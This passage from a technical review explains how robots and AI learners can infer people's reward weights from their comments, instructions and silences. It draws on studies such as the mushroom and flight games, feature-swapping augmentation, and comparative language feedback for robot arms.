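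A pragmatic learner can reverse this reasoning to infer the weights from the words, but it needs the value of H, the speaker's horizon. In Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated learners that assumed a long horizon when the speaker's was short overgeneralised and did worse than literal learners. Milli and Dragan had already warned in 2020 about learners that wrongly assume a person is teaching them. Sumers and colleagues therefore treat H as unknown. The learner starts by assigning equal probability to several horizons, then updates its beliefs about the horizon and the weights together. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the current patch, so the learner generalises cautiously, while a description suggests that she was thinking further ahead.

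### What people told the tourists

*How to talk so AI will learn* tested these ideas on people. The researchers recruited 119 participants and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each played a guide who knew the value of every feature and advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 pieces of advice. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three more that the guide could not see. Participants built their advice from drop-down menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out how the tourists did.

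As the model predicts, participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more. Nearly all participants used both. What they said changed a lot between one patch and two, and much less between two and four.

The researchers then gave the advice to several artificial learners and measured the average reward each would earn across all possible patches, where random picking earns 0 and perfect picking earns 1.75. The second measure was regret, the total reward a learner lost over 25 choices compared with always making the best one. In this second test, the learners also learned from the result of each choice.

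| Learner | Average reward across patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic learner beat the literal one. Surprisingly, the learner that had to infer the horizon scored higher than the one that was given it. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not follow the theory exactly even when the experiment fixed the horizon, so a learner with some freedom to reinterpret their advice had an advantage. But the margin is only 0.01, and it depends on β. The researchers chose β = 3 because it gave good scores on this advice, and at β = 2 both learners scored 0.93.

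The order reversed on regret, where the learner with a known horizon did slightly better (p = 0.03). This is probably because a learner that is uncertain about the horizon is also less certain about the weights, which increases its regret while it explores. Both differences are tiny compared with the effect of having any advice, which cut regret by about two points even for the literal learner.

The gains came entirely from instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, the learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal learner, but on the 1,569 descriptions it earned 0.07 less. A literal learner gets very little from an instruction, because "take the spotted red one" gives it no information about a patch without that mushroom. It also follows instructions too rigidly. More than half of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom, and a literal learner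 told to take solid green ones kept taking them after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were better. A learner could avoid much of this by treating the instruction as an ordinary choice between three mushrooms, with no theory of helpful speech.

The pragmatic learner's worse performance on descriptions is more worrying for anyone who wants to learn from comments, which are often statements about features. It seems to happen because the model assumes that speakers may exaggerate. Given the message that spots are worth +1, the pragmatic learner assigns a substantial probability to +2, because a speaker who cares only about results might choose either message. But the participants almost always chose true descriptions, even when a false one would have earned the tourist more, so the literal learner was right to take the descriptions at face value.

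A follow-up, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), separated the two motives with a new game. Participants cared about both the truth of what they said and its effect on the listener's choice. When the two conflicted, they made a graded trade-off, giving up more of one when holding to it would do more harm to the other. A better speaker model would therefore restore the informative goal of basic RSA alongside the reward goal and give each a weight. Those weights would have to come from data on how people talk to the system in question, since someone calling out to a robot about to spill coffee may care less about precision than a participant choosing what to say from a menu.

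### Pointing at an option and describing a preference

In the flight game of Lin and colleagues, a customer with hidden weights told an assistant which of three flights to book, over as many as six rounds. Some messages mainly pointed to a flight and others mainly described the customer's preferences, so the researchers modelled the speaker as a mixture:

P(u | w, options) = α × P_point(u | w, options) + (1 − α) × P_describe(u | w)

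In the pointing part, the speaker finds the flight with the highest reward and chooses words that would lead a listener to that flight. In the describing part, she chooses words that fit her weights, regardless of which flights are available. The researchers set α to 0.5 and trained neural networks on the players' messages to supply the probabilities.

Each part can pick up information that the other misses. If a customer asks for the cheap flight with few stops, the describing part learns about her preferences on price and stops. The pointing part treats her choice of flight as evidence about every feature, so if that flight also arrives latest of the three, it raises the probability that she likes late arrivals, although she never mentioned the time. A robot makes the same inference when a person silently chooses between motions.

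The researchers measured held-out accuracy by using each learner's estimated weights to pick the best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Learner | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pointing only | 52.8% |
| Describing only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Knows 2 of the 8 weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows 3 of the 8 weights exactly | 60.2% |

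The mixture was significantly better than either part, but it gained only 1.3 points over describing alone. After several messages, the learner still knew only roughly as much as someone who had seen just three of the eight weights on the customer's screen.

A learner that was told which part would work best for each message reached 62.9%, so there is room to improve. It is hard to tell which part applies to a message such as "the cheap jetblue flight". Basic comprehension mistakes also caused some errors, as the network that matched messages to flights was right only 74% of the time. Letting customers click on the flight they wanted would remove that source of error.

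Lin and colleagues also tested whether modelling the speaker helps. They built two versions that inferred weights directly from words, without calculating how likely a speaker with those weights would be to choose those words over others. These versions reached 53.6% and 52.7%. They seem to have lacked the pointing part, so the fair comparison is with describing alone, which reached 57.8%. This suggests that treating a message as a choice among messages adds four or five points, and it is some of the best evidence in this literature that doing so helps with free text.

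### Repeating the same preference

The describing part helped most in the early rounds and the pointing part in later ones. Lin and colleagues explain that customers tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, so the first message or two revealed what mattered most. Later messages often repeated these features, while each new choice of flight gave new information about all eight.

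The preference for extreme features supports the assumption that importance guides mentions, at least among players who can see the weights. The repetition is a problem for learners that treat each comment as independent evidence, as this one does. The three candidate owners from before mind closeness and speed with strengths of 3 and 0, 3 and 2, or 1 and 2. After one mention of closeness, their probabilities were 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. After five mentions, treated as independent choices, they are 0.79, 0.21 and 0.001. But an owner who has settled on a complaint may just repeat it. The robot then learns very little from the later mentions, and the probabilities should stay close to what they were after the first.

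A helpful speaker might not repeat herself. Once the robot has understood the point about the laptop, the most useful remark would be about something else. People in the flight game may have repeated themselves because they couldn't tell how much the assistant had understood, or because they wrote each message for the three flights on the screen. A model of comments over time would need to specify why people repeat themselves, because a repeated complaint can also mean that the robot ignored the first one.

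### How far the tests reach

Neither experiment shows that the models can predict what someone would say unprompted. The mushroom guides couldn't mention anything outside the menus, and the researchers had removed neutral features such as "red" from the descriptions. Participants therefore never had to decide whether to mention a feature that made no difference. They could describe only one feature at a time, so the study doesn't show when people mention two.

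Players of the flight game typed freely, but the learner compared each message with a fixed list of short, digit-free messages taken from the training data. As the coffee example showed, adding ten ways of saying "slow down" to such a list can change what a learner infers from a comment about something else. A list of real messages is better than an invented one because common meanings appear on it more often, but the learner's inferences still depend on what players of one game happened to type.

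A more serious limitation is that Lin and colleagues evaluated their learner on the 91 highest-scoring games, about 11% of the total, because those pairs communicated most effectively. Speakers in those games are the most likely to behave like the helpful speaker in the model, so the result is closer to an estimate of how well the method works with good communicators than with everybody. It would be useful to know the accuracy on the 91 lowest-scoring games, where a customer may have been vague, hurried or contradictory.

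As in other games with assigned preferences, people also had an unusually strong reason to be informative. Customers in the flight game were told that they hoped their assistant would eventually book flights without help, which is close to an instruction to adopt a long horizon. The pair lost 100 points for a wrong booking but only 20 for a request for another message.

Teachers in the earlier game with coloured shapes mostly praised or criticised what the learner had just done, whereas speakers in the mushroom study could give instructions and descriptions but not judgements such as "not a good move". To cover such judgements, the speaker model would need a rule for how a listener changes its behaviour after hearing one, and people may not all follow the same rule.

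### Language models as speakers

Large language models can avoid the need for fixed lists because they can assign a probability to any sentence. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) prompts a language model to role-play a person with a particular goal, then computes how likely that person would be to say what the user actually said. "I want a cake" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles, so it raises the estimated probability that the user wants cocoa. Using candidate reward weights in place of goals would turn this into a comment model that needs no fixed list.

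In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with ten video games in which players saw only coloured squares and had to discover what each colour did. After a game, players wrote a message to help a stranger who had never played it. An artificial learner kept a set of candidate rulebooks. For each one, it used the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B to estimate how probable the message would be from a player who believed those rules, and it combined this estimate with evidence from its own play. A message such as "avoid yellow at all cost!" therefore favours the rulebooks in which yellow is deadly.

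Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the artificial learner. But the artificial learner gained more from advice written by another artificial learner than from human advice. This held even when the artificial adviser had seen only what a human player had seen, so the difference came from how people wrote rather than what they knew. People used analogies ("orange is like terminator"), gave general tips on how to play and described how confused they felt. In one fast game, they often left out important rules they had discovered.

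Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model is not an accurate model of human speakers. They argue that this matters little, because the update uses only how the probability of a message differs between rulebooks. This is true of errors that affect every rulebook equally, but not of an error in how thorough the speaker is. Suppose a language model predicts that owners who dislike speed will mention it 90% of the time, but real owners do so only half the time, and owners who don't mind speed never bring it up. If the robot begins with even odds and the owner's comment leaves speed out, the probability that she dislikes it should fall to 33%, but the robot will lower it to 9%.

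More capable language models won't necessarily fix this. LLaMA-3.1-70B's successors interpret analogies and stray remarks much better, but a model that writes more complete advice could be a worse stand-in for a person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

Some recent systems rely on a language model's judgement instead of assigning a probability to the words. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) asks a language model which of two sets of goals is more likely given the conversation. It repeats this in a tournament and turns the wins and losses into a belief about each set. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person building something with a robot would do under each possible goal, then judges how well those predictions match what the person did. These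 methods probably use a lot of common sense about why people say things, but their assumptions about what people mention are implicit in the language model's judgement, so a designer can't easily inspect or correct them.

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) tested language models in the same kind of game that the mushroom guides played. Training on human feedback made the models both more honest and more helpful. Asking them to reason step by step pushed them further towards helpfulness, sometimes at the expense of honesty, whereas the human guides had mostly stuck to the truth. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fitted an RSA speaker to language models' replies to measure how the models weigh being informative against being kind and making a good impression. Researchers could fit the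 same speaker to people's comments, which would give them a way to interpret remarks like the dinner guest's "certainly healthy".

A researcher could use the flight messages to check directly whether a language model is a good enough stand-in for a person. The researcher would give the model each customer's weights and the three flights, ask it for a message, and count the features it mentions. If it mentions price twice as often as the customers did, or lists five preferences where they gave one, the researcher can correct its mention probabilities before a robot relies on them.

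## What silence about a feature means

A person commenting on a robot's motion names one or two features and leaves out many others. When the coffee robot's owner says "too close to the laptop", she doesn't mention the robot's speed, the angle of the cup or the noise of the motors.

She could have at least five reasons for not mentioning a feature, and they have different consequences for its reward weight.

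| Why she didn't mention the feature | What follows for its weight |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter to her | The weight is close to zero |
| It was already satisfactory | The weight may be large, and the robot should leave the feature as it is |
| Something else was more urgent | The weight may be large, but the feature cost her less this time than the one she named |
| She didn't notice it | Nothing |
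| She found it hard to put into words | Very little, and the weight may be large |

If a robot delivers coffee upright, an owner who would be furious about a spill and an owner who uses a sealed flask will both say nothing about the angle of the cup. The robot can keep the cup upright for both, but it would be wrong to conclude from their silence that neither cares.

Economists face a similar problem in surveys where people choose between options with several attributes, such as journeys with different prices and durations. Some people say afterwards that they ignored an attribute. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports that some of them did so because the attribute made no difference to them, while others gave different reasons. The standard analysis drops ignored attributes, which leaves out the people who don't care about them and can bias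 the results. It would also be wrong to treat everyone who reports ignoring an attribute as indifferent to it, because they often still respond to it, though less strongly than other people do.

What people notice depends partly on what an experimenter shows them. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) gives the example of a survey that describes election candidates only by age and gender. Respondents will probably focus on those two attributes, although they might pay little attention to them in a real election.

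Asking people for reasons can change what they choose. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had people evaluate two types of poster and choose one to take home. Those who first thought about their reasons chose a different type from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers suggest that people who look for reasons focus on attributes that are easy to verbalise. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed why they liked certain strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. A robot that asks its owner to explain a choice may therefore get a worse choice as well as an incomplete explanation.

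### Silence about a whole action

Researchers have measured silence most directly in a simpler setting, where a trainer can reward an action, punish it or do nothing. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) examined 227 sessions in which people taught a virtual agent. In 125, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions but seldom punished wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and punished wrong ones. In 6, the trainer mostly just punished, and in 3, the trainer rarely responded.

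A trainer's habits determine what her silence means. Let μ₊ be the probability that she says nothing about an action she considers correct, μ₋ the same for an action she considers wrong, and ε the probability that she misjudges an action. Then

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the trainer mostly gives rewards, with μ₊ at 0.1 and μ₋ at 0.9. She is silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones, so her silence lowers the probability that an action was correct from 50% to 18%. Silence from a trainer with the opposite habits raises it from 50% to 82%. Loftin and colleagues' agents could estimate a trainer's habits while learning from her, and they needed less feedback than agents that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

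*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 26 volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. They were silent about 30% of the time, and the learner did better when it treated silence as a sign that the action was good. This held even when volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better.

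The results are compatible if most of the recorded actions were good. If 90% of actions are correct, silence from the trainer who mostly gives rewards still leaves a 66% chance that an action was correct, so "good" is the better guess. Cederborg and colleagues found some support for this explanation, because marking every action in the recordings as good helped the learner more than marking every action as bad.

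Owners probably have similar habits when they talk about features. Silence about speed is mild approval from an owner who only complains, but it may be mild disapproval from one who mostly gives praise. Telling people what their silence will mean isn't a reliable fix. When volunteers heard that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, their feedback became less useful, and the learner's average score fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other.

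### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

The simplest view of silence is that an unmentioned feature doesn't matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Andi Peng and colleagues used this assumption to create extra training data. The pragmatic learner of Sumers and colleagues uses it to lower the weights of unmentioned features after each comment.

In this method, a person compares two options, such as two mushrooms. She says which she prefers overall and which she prefers on each feature, such as colour or smell. She then says, in her own words, which features were important to her choice.

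The first two answers go into a joint loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

loss = (1 − λ) × loss on options + λ × loss on features

The loss on options is the usual one for comparisons, −log P for each pair, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.13 if the model assigned that choice a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it assigned 12%. The loss on features applies the same formula to each feature separately, using only the reward from that feature. The mixing weight λ (β in the paper) worked best at 0.5.

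The method uses the person's description of what mattered to choose which feature values to swap. In the paper's example, each option has two features. The person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says that the first feature was the important one, perhaps because it measures poison. The method then swaps the values of the second feature and records that she would still prefer the option with no poison, ⟨0, 2⟩, to ⟨10, 1⟩.

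A learner that saw only the original choice could conclude that she dislikes the second feature, because the option she chose has less of it. In the new pair, the option she supposedly prefers has more of it. With weights w₁ and w₂, the reward gaps in the two pairs are −10w₁ − w₂ and −10w₁ + w₂, so changing w₂ raises one gap by as much as it lowers the other. For any given w₁, the combined loss on the two pairs is smallest when w₂ is zero. Swapping therefore pulls the weights of unmentioned features towards zero, although other comparisons can outweigh this effect.

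Each combination of unmentioned features gives another swap, so k unmentioned features produce up to 2ᵏ − 1 new pairs. If a person names one of six features, her single answer becomes as many as 32 training examples. The 31 new ones all rest on the same assumption about her silence, so they are much weaker evidence than 31 more answers from her would be.

Peng and colleagues considered asking people directly which features were irrelevant. They decided against it because the answer seemed redundant and the list could be long.

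### How well it worked

The first tests used simulated people. Each mushroom had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. The true reward depended on all six features, three of them or only one. The researchers measured how much probability a learned reward gave to the best mushroom under the true reward after a given number of comparisons.

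The full method needed the fewest comparisons, and plain comparisons did worst. Using only the feature questions or only the swaps gave results in between. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected, because someone who cares about only one of the six features leaves five to swap. Peng and colleagues argue that real preferences usually depend on only a few features.

However, the simulated people always named exactly the features that affected their reward, so their silence about a feature could only mean that it didn't matter. These tests therefore show how useful the assumption is when it is true, but not how often it is true.

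In the second test, Peng and colleagues used 20 sets of weights on eight flight features, together with descriptions written by players of Lin and colleagues' flight game, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The full method again learned faster than plain comparisons.

In this test, silence about a feature often can't have meant indifference. The possible weights were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If they were equally likely, only one or two of the eight features would typically have had a weight of zero, yet the player quoted above left six unmentioned. The method still helped, perhaps because the features people left out tended to have smaller weights. The method also had the answers to the feature questions, so its advantage over plain comparisons doesn't show how much the swaps contributed.

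Finally, 36 people in a study each answered 30 questions about mushrooms, covering the same six reward functions as the simulations. Twelve people only compared mushrooms, another 12 also compared their features, and the last 12 did both and described what was important. The rewards learned from the last group were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

The study also measured effort. People who compared features as well as mushrooms found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than people who compared only mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty (p = 0.43), frustration (p = 0.19) or time (p = 0.41). Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is a more natural way to give feedback. But the people who wrote descriptions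 had to answer the feature questions too, so it is odd that they showed no significant increase in effort. With 12 people in each group, differences between individuals could easily hide a real increase.

Participants also worked from a printed reward function, which they had learned to read and add up. They could see which features had no effect on the score, so they had little reason to leave out an important one. The study can't show what people omit when the preferences are their own, or whether explaining a choice changes it, as it did with the posters.

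### When a swap creates a false label

Suppose the coffee robot shows its owner two motions. It holds the cup upright in both, but the first passes close to the laptop and the second stays away from it. She picks the second and says the laptop was what mattered. She also cares a great deal about the cup staying upright, but that didn't help her choose between the two motions.

A carelessly written program could now generate a pair in which the distant motion tips the cup over and the close one keeps it upright, and record that she prefers the distant motion. That label would be false, because she would much rather be worried by a close motion than have her coffee spilled.

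Peng and colleagues anticipated the problem and describe two versions of their method. The first gives unmentioned features any possible value, which assumes that those features never matter. The second only swaps the values that appear in the pair, which assumes that those features didn't matter for this choice. They used the second because it is more cautious, and left a comparison for later work. In the cup example, the second version solves the problem completely, since swapping "upright" for "upright" changes nothing.

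It also works if the values differ slightly but both are acceptable, provided that each feature affects the reward separately. It can fail if features interact. Suppose the distant motion is fast with a level cup, and the close one is slow with a tilted cup. Neither spills, because coffee stays in a tilted cup if the robot moves slowly. The owner again picks the distant motion because of her laptop. Swapping only the tilt makes the distant motion fast with a tilted cup, which spills. The program wrongly records that she prefers it, even though every value in the new pair came from the motions she saw.

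A linear reward can't represent such interactions, so Peng and colleagues' setting excludes them. They acknowledge that their assumption about features doesn't always hold. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without separate preferences about size, colour or bounciness.

Even with a linear reward, swaps between seen values can produce false labels. If the chosen option is better by G in total, and the swapped features account for S of that, the gap after the swap is G − 2S. The label is false if S is more than half of G. Suppose the distant motion is better by 2 on closeness and by 1 each on speed, noise and height, for a total of 5. The owner names closeness as the most important feature. Swapping one other feature leaves a gap of 3, swapping two leaves 1, and swapping all three leaves −1. So one of the seven new labels is false, even though the owner's answer was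 honest and correct.

Correct labels can be misleading too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner would choose the distant motion 99% of the time in the original pair but only 73% of the time after two features are swapped. The method copies her original answer to the changed pair, so it underestimates the weights on both features. Restricting the values removes the worst errors but doesn't help with a feature that mattered less than the one she mentioned.

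### Gentler ways to treat unmentioned features

Many reward models have no list of features to swap. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that represents each motion as a list of numbers. A language model turns the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space of these lists. The method can then split the reward of each motion into a part along this direction and a remainder.

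The researchers tried two rules for the remainder, each corresponding to one of the explanations for silence. The strict rule treats everything unmentioned as irrelevant. It requires the remainder to be equal in both motions, so that only the stated reason can explain the choice. The soft rule treats everything unmentioned as less important, and requires only that the stated reason explain more of the difference than the remainder does.

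In one set of tests, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the colour of the larger cube never changed within a task, so a learner could mistake a preference about size for one about colour. The test then swapped the colours. Another set used pushing tasks with a misleading background colour. In those tasks the reasons varied, and features that nobody mentioned often affected the choice too. The figures are the rates at which each learned reward picked the right motion after the colours changed.

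| Learner | Picking up the larger cube | Placing the larger cube | Pushing | Pushing past a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60% | 82% | 37% | 23% |
| Comparisons plus a loss on the stated reason | 62% | 80% | – | – |
| Strict rule | 82% | 94% | 71% | 76% |
| Soft rule | 63% | 81% | 79% | 90% |

The strict rule did better when only size mattered, and the soft rule did better when other features mattered too. An exception was an unfamiliar task with varied reasons, where the strict rule did slightly better (66% against 63%). Still, the pattern suggests that a designer should use the strict rule only with good reason to believe that people mention everything relevant.

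The learner with a loss on the stated reason adapts Peng and colleagues' method but includes no swaps, so its poor results are little evidence about swapping. Removing the rule about unmentioned features was a better test of what silence contributes. Without that rule, average accuracy on the cube tasks with swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%, so much of the method's benefit came from its assumption about those features.

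Hwang and colleagues also tried giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, and accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. The learner treated pairs without a reason as ordinary comparisons and inferred nothing from the missing reason. However, a program generated all the reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks the reason was always complete.

Mistakes about what a person meant are less harmful if the learner can recover from them. *Masked IRL*, which learns from demonstrations and instructions, uses GPT-4o to mark which parts of the robot's situation an instruction concerns. It compares two ways to use these marks. One sets the unmarked parts to zero, so the reward model can't use them. The other adds random noise to each unmarked part and penalises the reward model if its score changes, which discourages it from using that part but doesn't prevent it.

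With perfect marks, both methods did better than a learner that received the instruction only as an extra input. With GPT-4o's marks, setting parts to zero worked poorly, while the penalty still worked well. When the instructions were clear, GPT-4o found every relevant part, though about a fifth of the parts it marked were irrelevant. When they were ambiguous, it missed about 9% of the relevant parts, and nearly half of those it marked were irrelevant. Missing a relevant part is a more serious error than marking an irrelevant one if the learner permanently loses access to the missed part.

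Text is harder to handle because a program can't swap the tone of two answers as easily as the colour of two mushrooms. Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example of a feature that would be hard to swap. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has language models rewrite answers instead. One of its methods takes pairs of answers that match on the qualities that should count and trains the reward model to ignore the remaining differences. Language models often make changes nobody asked for when rewriting, such as making an answer more formal, and this training partly compensates for that.

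### How much an omission should count

All of these methods fix in advance what silence means. In the Rational Speech Acts framework, the listener instead infers it from what else the speaker could have said. *Learning from Omission* (McDowell and Goodman, 2019) used this kind of reasoning while a program was still learning what words mean, whereas earlier systems had mostly added it after training. McDowell and Goodman tested the idea on reference games, in which a speaker describes an object so that a listener can pick it out. If a speaker calls an object "blue" when the more helpful word "turquoise" was available, the listener has some evidence that "turquoise" doesn't fit.

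Training with this reasoning made the program interpret descriptions more accurately, especially when it had little data or the language was complex. McDowell and Goodman studied word meanings, not people's preferences. But their approach has an advantage over a fixed rule, because the strength of the conclusion can depend on how likely the speaker was to use the missing word.

A robot could treat its owner's silence about speed in the same way. Suppose that an owner who dislikes fast motion mentions it only if she notices it, thinks it worth mentioning and can put it into words. If these have probabilities of 70%, 60% and 90%, each given the ones before, she mentions fast motion 38% of the time and says nothing the other 62%. An owner who doesn't mind speed never mentions it. If the robot moved fast and started with a 50% probability that its owner dislikes speed, her silence should lower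 that to 38%. If she was watching her laptop and had only a 20% chance of noticing the speed, it should fall only to 47%. If the robot moved slowly, it should stay at 50%, because she had nothing to complain about.

Swapping is closer to assuming that an owner who cares about speed always says so. To do better, a designer needs estimates of what people notice and what they find worth saying. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that, under two models of choice, an analyst can separate attention from preference by observing choices where only some of the attributes are shown. Comparisons based on a single attribute reveal how a person ranks the options on that attribute, and choices involving a lone option reveal how much attention the attribute gets. Online shops often have such data because customers filter products by one attribute at a time.

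The robot can't hide a motion's speed from its owner, but it can show her two motions that differ only in speed. If she keeps choosing the slow one, her earlier silence about speed didn't mean she was indifferent to it. The test doesn't show whether she would notice speed on an ordinary morning, because the comparison draws her attention to it. It also takes an extra question for each feature, so the robot should ask only about features where the answer could change how it delivers the coffee.

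## Using comments to teach robots

Asking people questions about a robot's behaviour is slow, because the robot must perform each motion before anyone can judge it, whereas a chatbot can write two answers in seconds. Motions are also harder to describe than the squares of a grid or the coloured shapes in a game. A recording of a robot arm may contain hundreds of steps, each with a camera image and 20 or more numbers about the arm's position. Somebody watching might object to a wobble or a hesitation that no designer thought to list as a feature.

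People also tend to speak while the robot is still moving. In the driving study by Abi Nader and colleagues, recording a remark took about one second, transcribing it took one or two, and interpreting it with a language model took another 0.8 to 3. With these delays, an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel more than half a metre before it could respond, so the robot has to store what it was doing when the person spoke.

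### Motions and sentences in one space

Timing matters less if people watch a whole motion and then say how the next one should differ, for example "move further from the pan". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from examples what such comments, called comparative language, mean. One neural network turns a motion into a list of numbers, and a language model called T5 turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Both lists belong to one learned space, where a motion is a point and a sentence is a direction, so "move faster" should point from slow motions towards fast ones.

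Each training example consists of two motions, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" fits whenever B is faster, even if nobody wants a faster robot. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here φ_A and φ_B are the positions of the motions and ψ is the direction of the sentence. The loss is small when the step from A to B points the same way as the sentence. A further term limits the size of the numbers in the lists, so that the networks can't reduce the loss just by making them all larger.

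The dimensions of a real learned space have no names, but suppose the space for the coffee robot has only two, distance from the laptop and slowness. Motion A is close and fast, at (−0.5, −0.5), and motion B is at (0.4, −0.3). The step from A to B is (0.9, 0.2). If "further from the laptop" is the direction (1, 0), the formula gives a 71% probability that this sentence fits the pair. "Slower", at (0, 1), gets 55%, because B is only slightly slower.

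In simulations of an arm lifting a cube and an arm pressing a button, sentences pointed the right way for 85% and 83% of new examples. These figures fell to 76% and 73% when the researchers left T5 unchanged and trained only the motion network.

The method doesn't need a list of features, but the researchers used one to create its training data. They wrote sentences about five features for the cube and three for the button, then used GPT-3.5 to produce over 600 variations for each task. A robot trained this way probably wouldn't understand a complaint about wobbling unless some of its training sentences described wobbles.

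### From a direction to a reward

The simplest use of the space is to correct the current motion. After each comment, the robot searches a set of recorded motions for the one that differs from the last motion in the direction of the comment. Yang and colleagues tested this for 15 rounds with simulated people. The motions improved but on average fell short of the best available, because the robot kept no record of each comment after acting on it and could alternate between good motions. The housing search tool that kept no record of earlier comments had the same problem.

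To remember what people want, the robot has to learn a reward. Yang and colleagues add the direction of the comment to the position of the motion to get the position of an imaginary motion with the requested change. In the coffee example, (−0.5, −0.5) plus (1, 0) is (0.5, −0.5), which is just as fast but stays away from the laptop. The robot treats the comment as a preference for the imaginary motion over the real one, and trains its reward model on that comparison with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

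So far, the robot has used only what the comment says. Yang and colleagues add another loss so that it also uses what the owner chose to comment on. She could have asked for any change, so they assume that the one she requested would improve the motion the most. The robot samples other comments from a list, works out the imaginary motion that each would produce, and records that she prefers the motion her own comment would produce.

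The three candidate owners from earlier show what the extra loss adds, if we assume that the reward is a weighted sum and that "slower" is the only alternative to "further from the laptop".

| Minds closeness, minds speed | Prefers the requested motion to the original | Prefers the requested motion to a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 3, 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 1, 2 | 73% | 27% |

Comparing the requested motion with a slower one can distinguish an owner who minds only closeness from one who also minds speed, which comparing it with the original can't do. This comparison gives the same probabilities as the softmax rule, which assumes that people tend to mention whatever matters most to them. The extra loss is therefore a comment model that uses the choice of feature as evidence of what the owner cares about. Like the softmax rule, it would give misleading results for an owner who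 mentioned closeness only because she was watching her laptop.

If the reward is a weighted sum, the original motion cancels out of both comparisons. The robot would then draw the same conclusion about speed whether it had been moving fast or slowly, although people have no need to ask a slow robot to slow down. The experiments used a neural network for the reward, which can make the conclusion depend on the original motion, but a few comments may not be enough to train it to do so.

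The same group had already pointed out what its method lacked. In *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote that learning preferences efficiently would require a "computational model of how humans select which feature to give language feedback about". Their experiments improved motions without learning a reward. Their simulated commenter named the feature on which the motion shown differed most from the best one, however little that feature mattered. The later simulated commenter, by Yang and colleagues, multiplies each difference by the feature's reward weight and then picks a feature by softmax.

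In simulation, training with both losses worked better than training with either one alone. This is good evidence that a commenter's choice of topic helps training when people choose by importance, as the simulated commenters largely did, but it can't show that real people choose that way.

### Choosing the next motion to show

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the system so that the robot next shows the motion whose comment should provide the most information about the reward. If the robot has already learned that its owner wants the cup kept away from the laptop, it gains little by showing her a near miss, because she would complain about the laptop whatever she thinks of the speed. A fast motion at a safe distance would be more useful.

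To predict what people will say, the robot needs an explicit comment model. Hirota and colleagues use

P(l | φ, w) = ψ_l · (w − φ) / Σ ψ_l′ · (w − φ)

where φ is the motion shown, ψ_l is the direction of comment l, and the sum runs over the possible comments l′. The list w holds the reward weights and is also the position of the person's ideal motion. These are the same because the researchers assume a linear reward and lists of length one, and the product of two such lists is largest when they are equal. A comment is therefore more likely the more directly it points from the motion shown towards the ideal.

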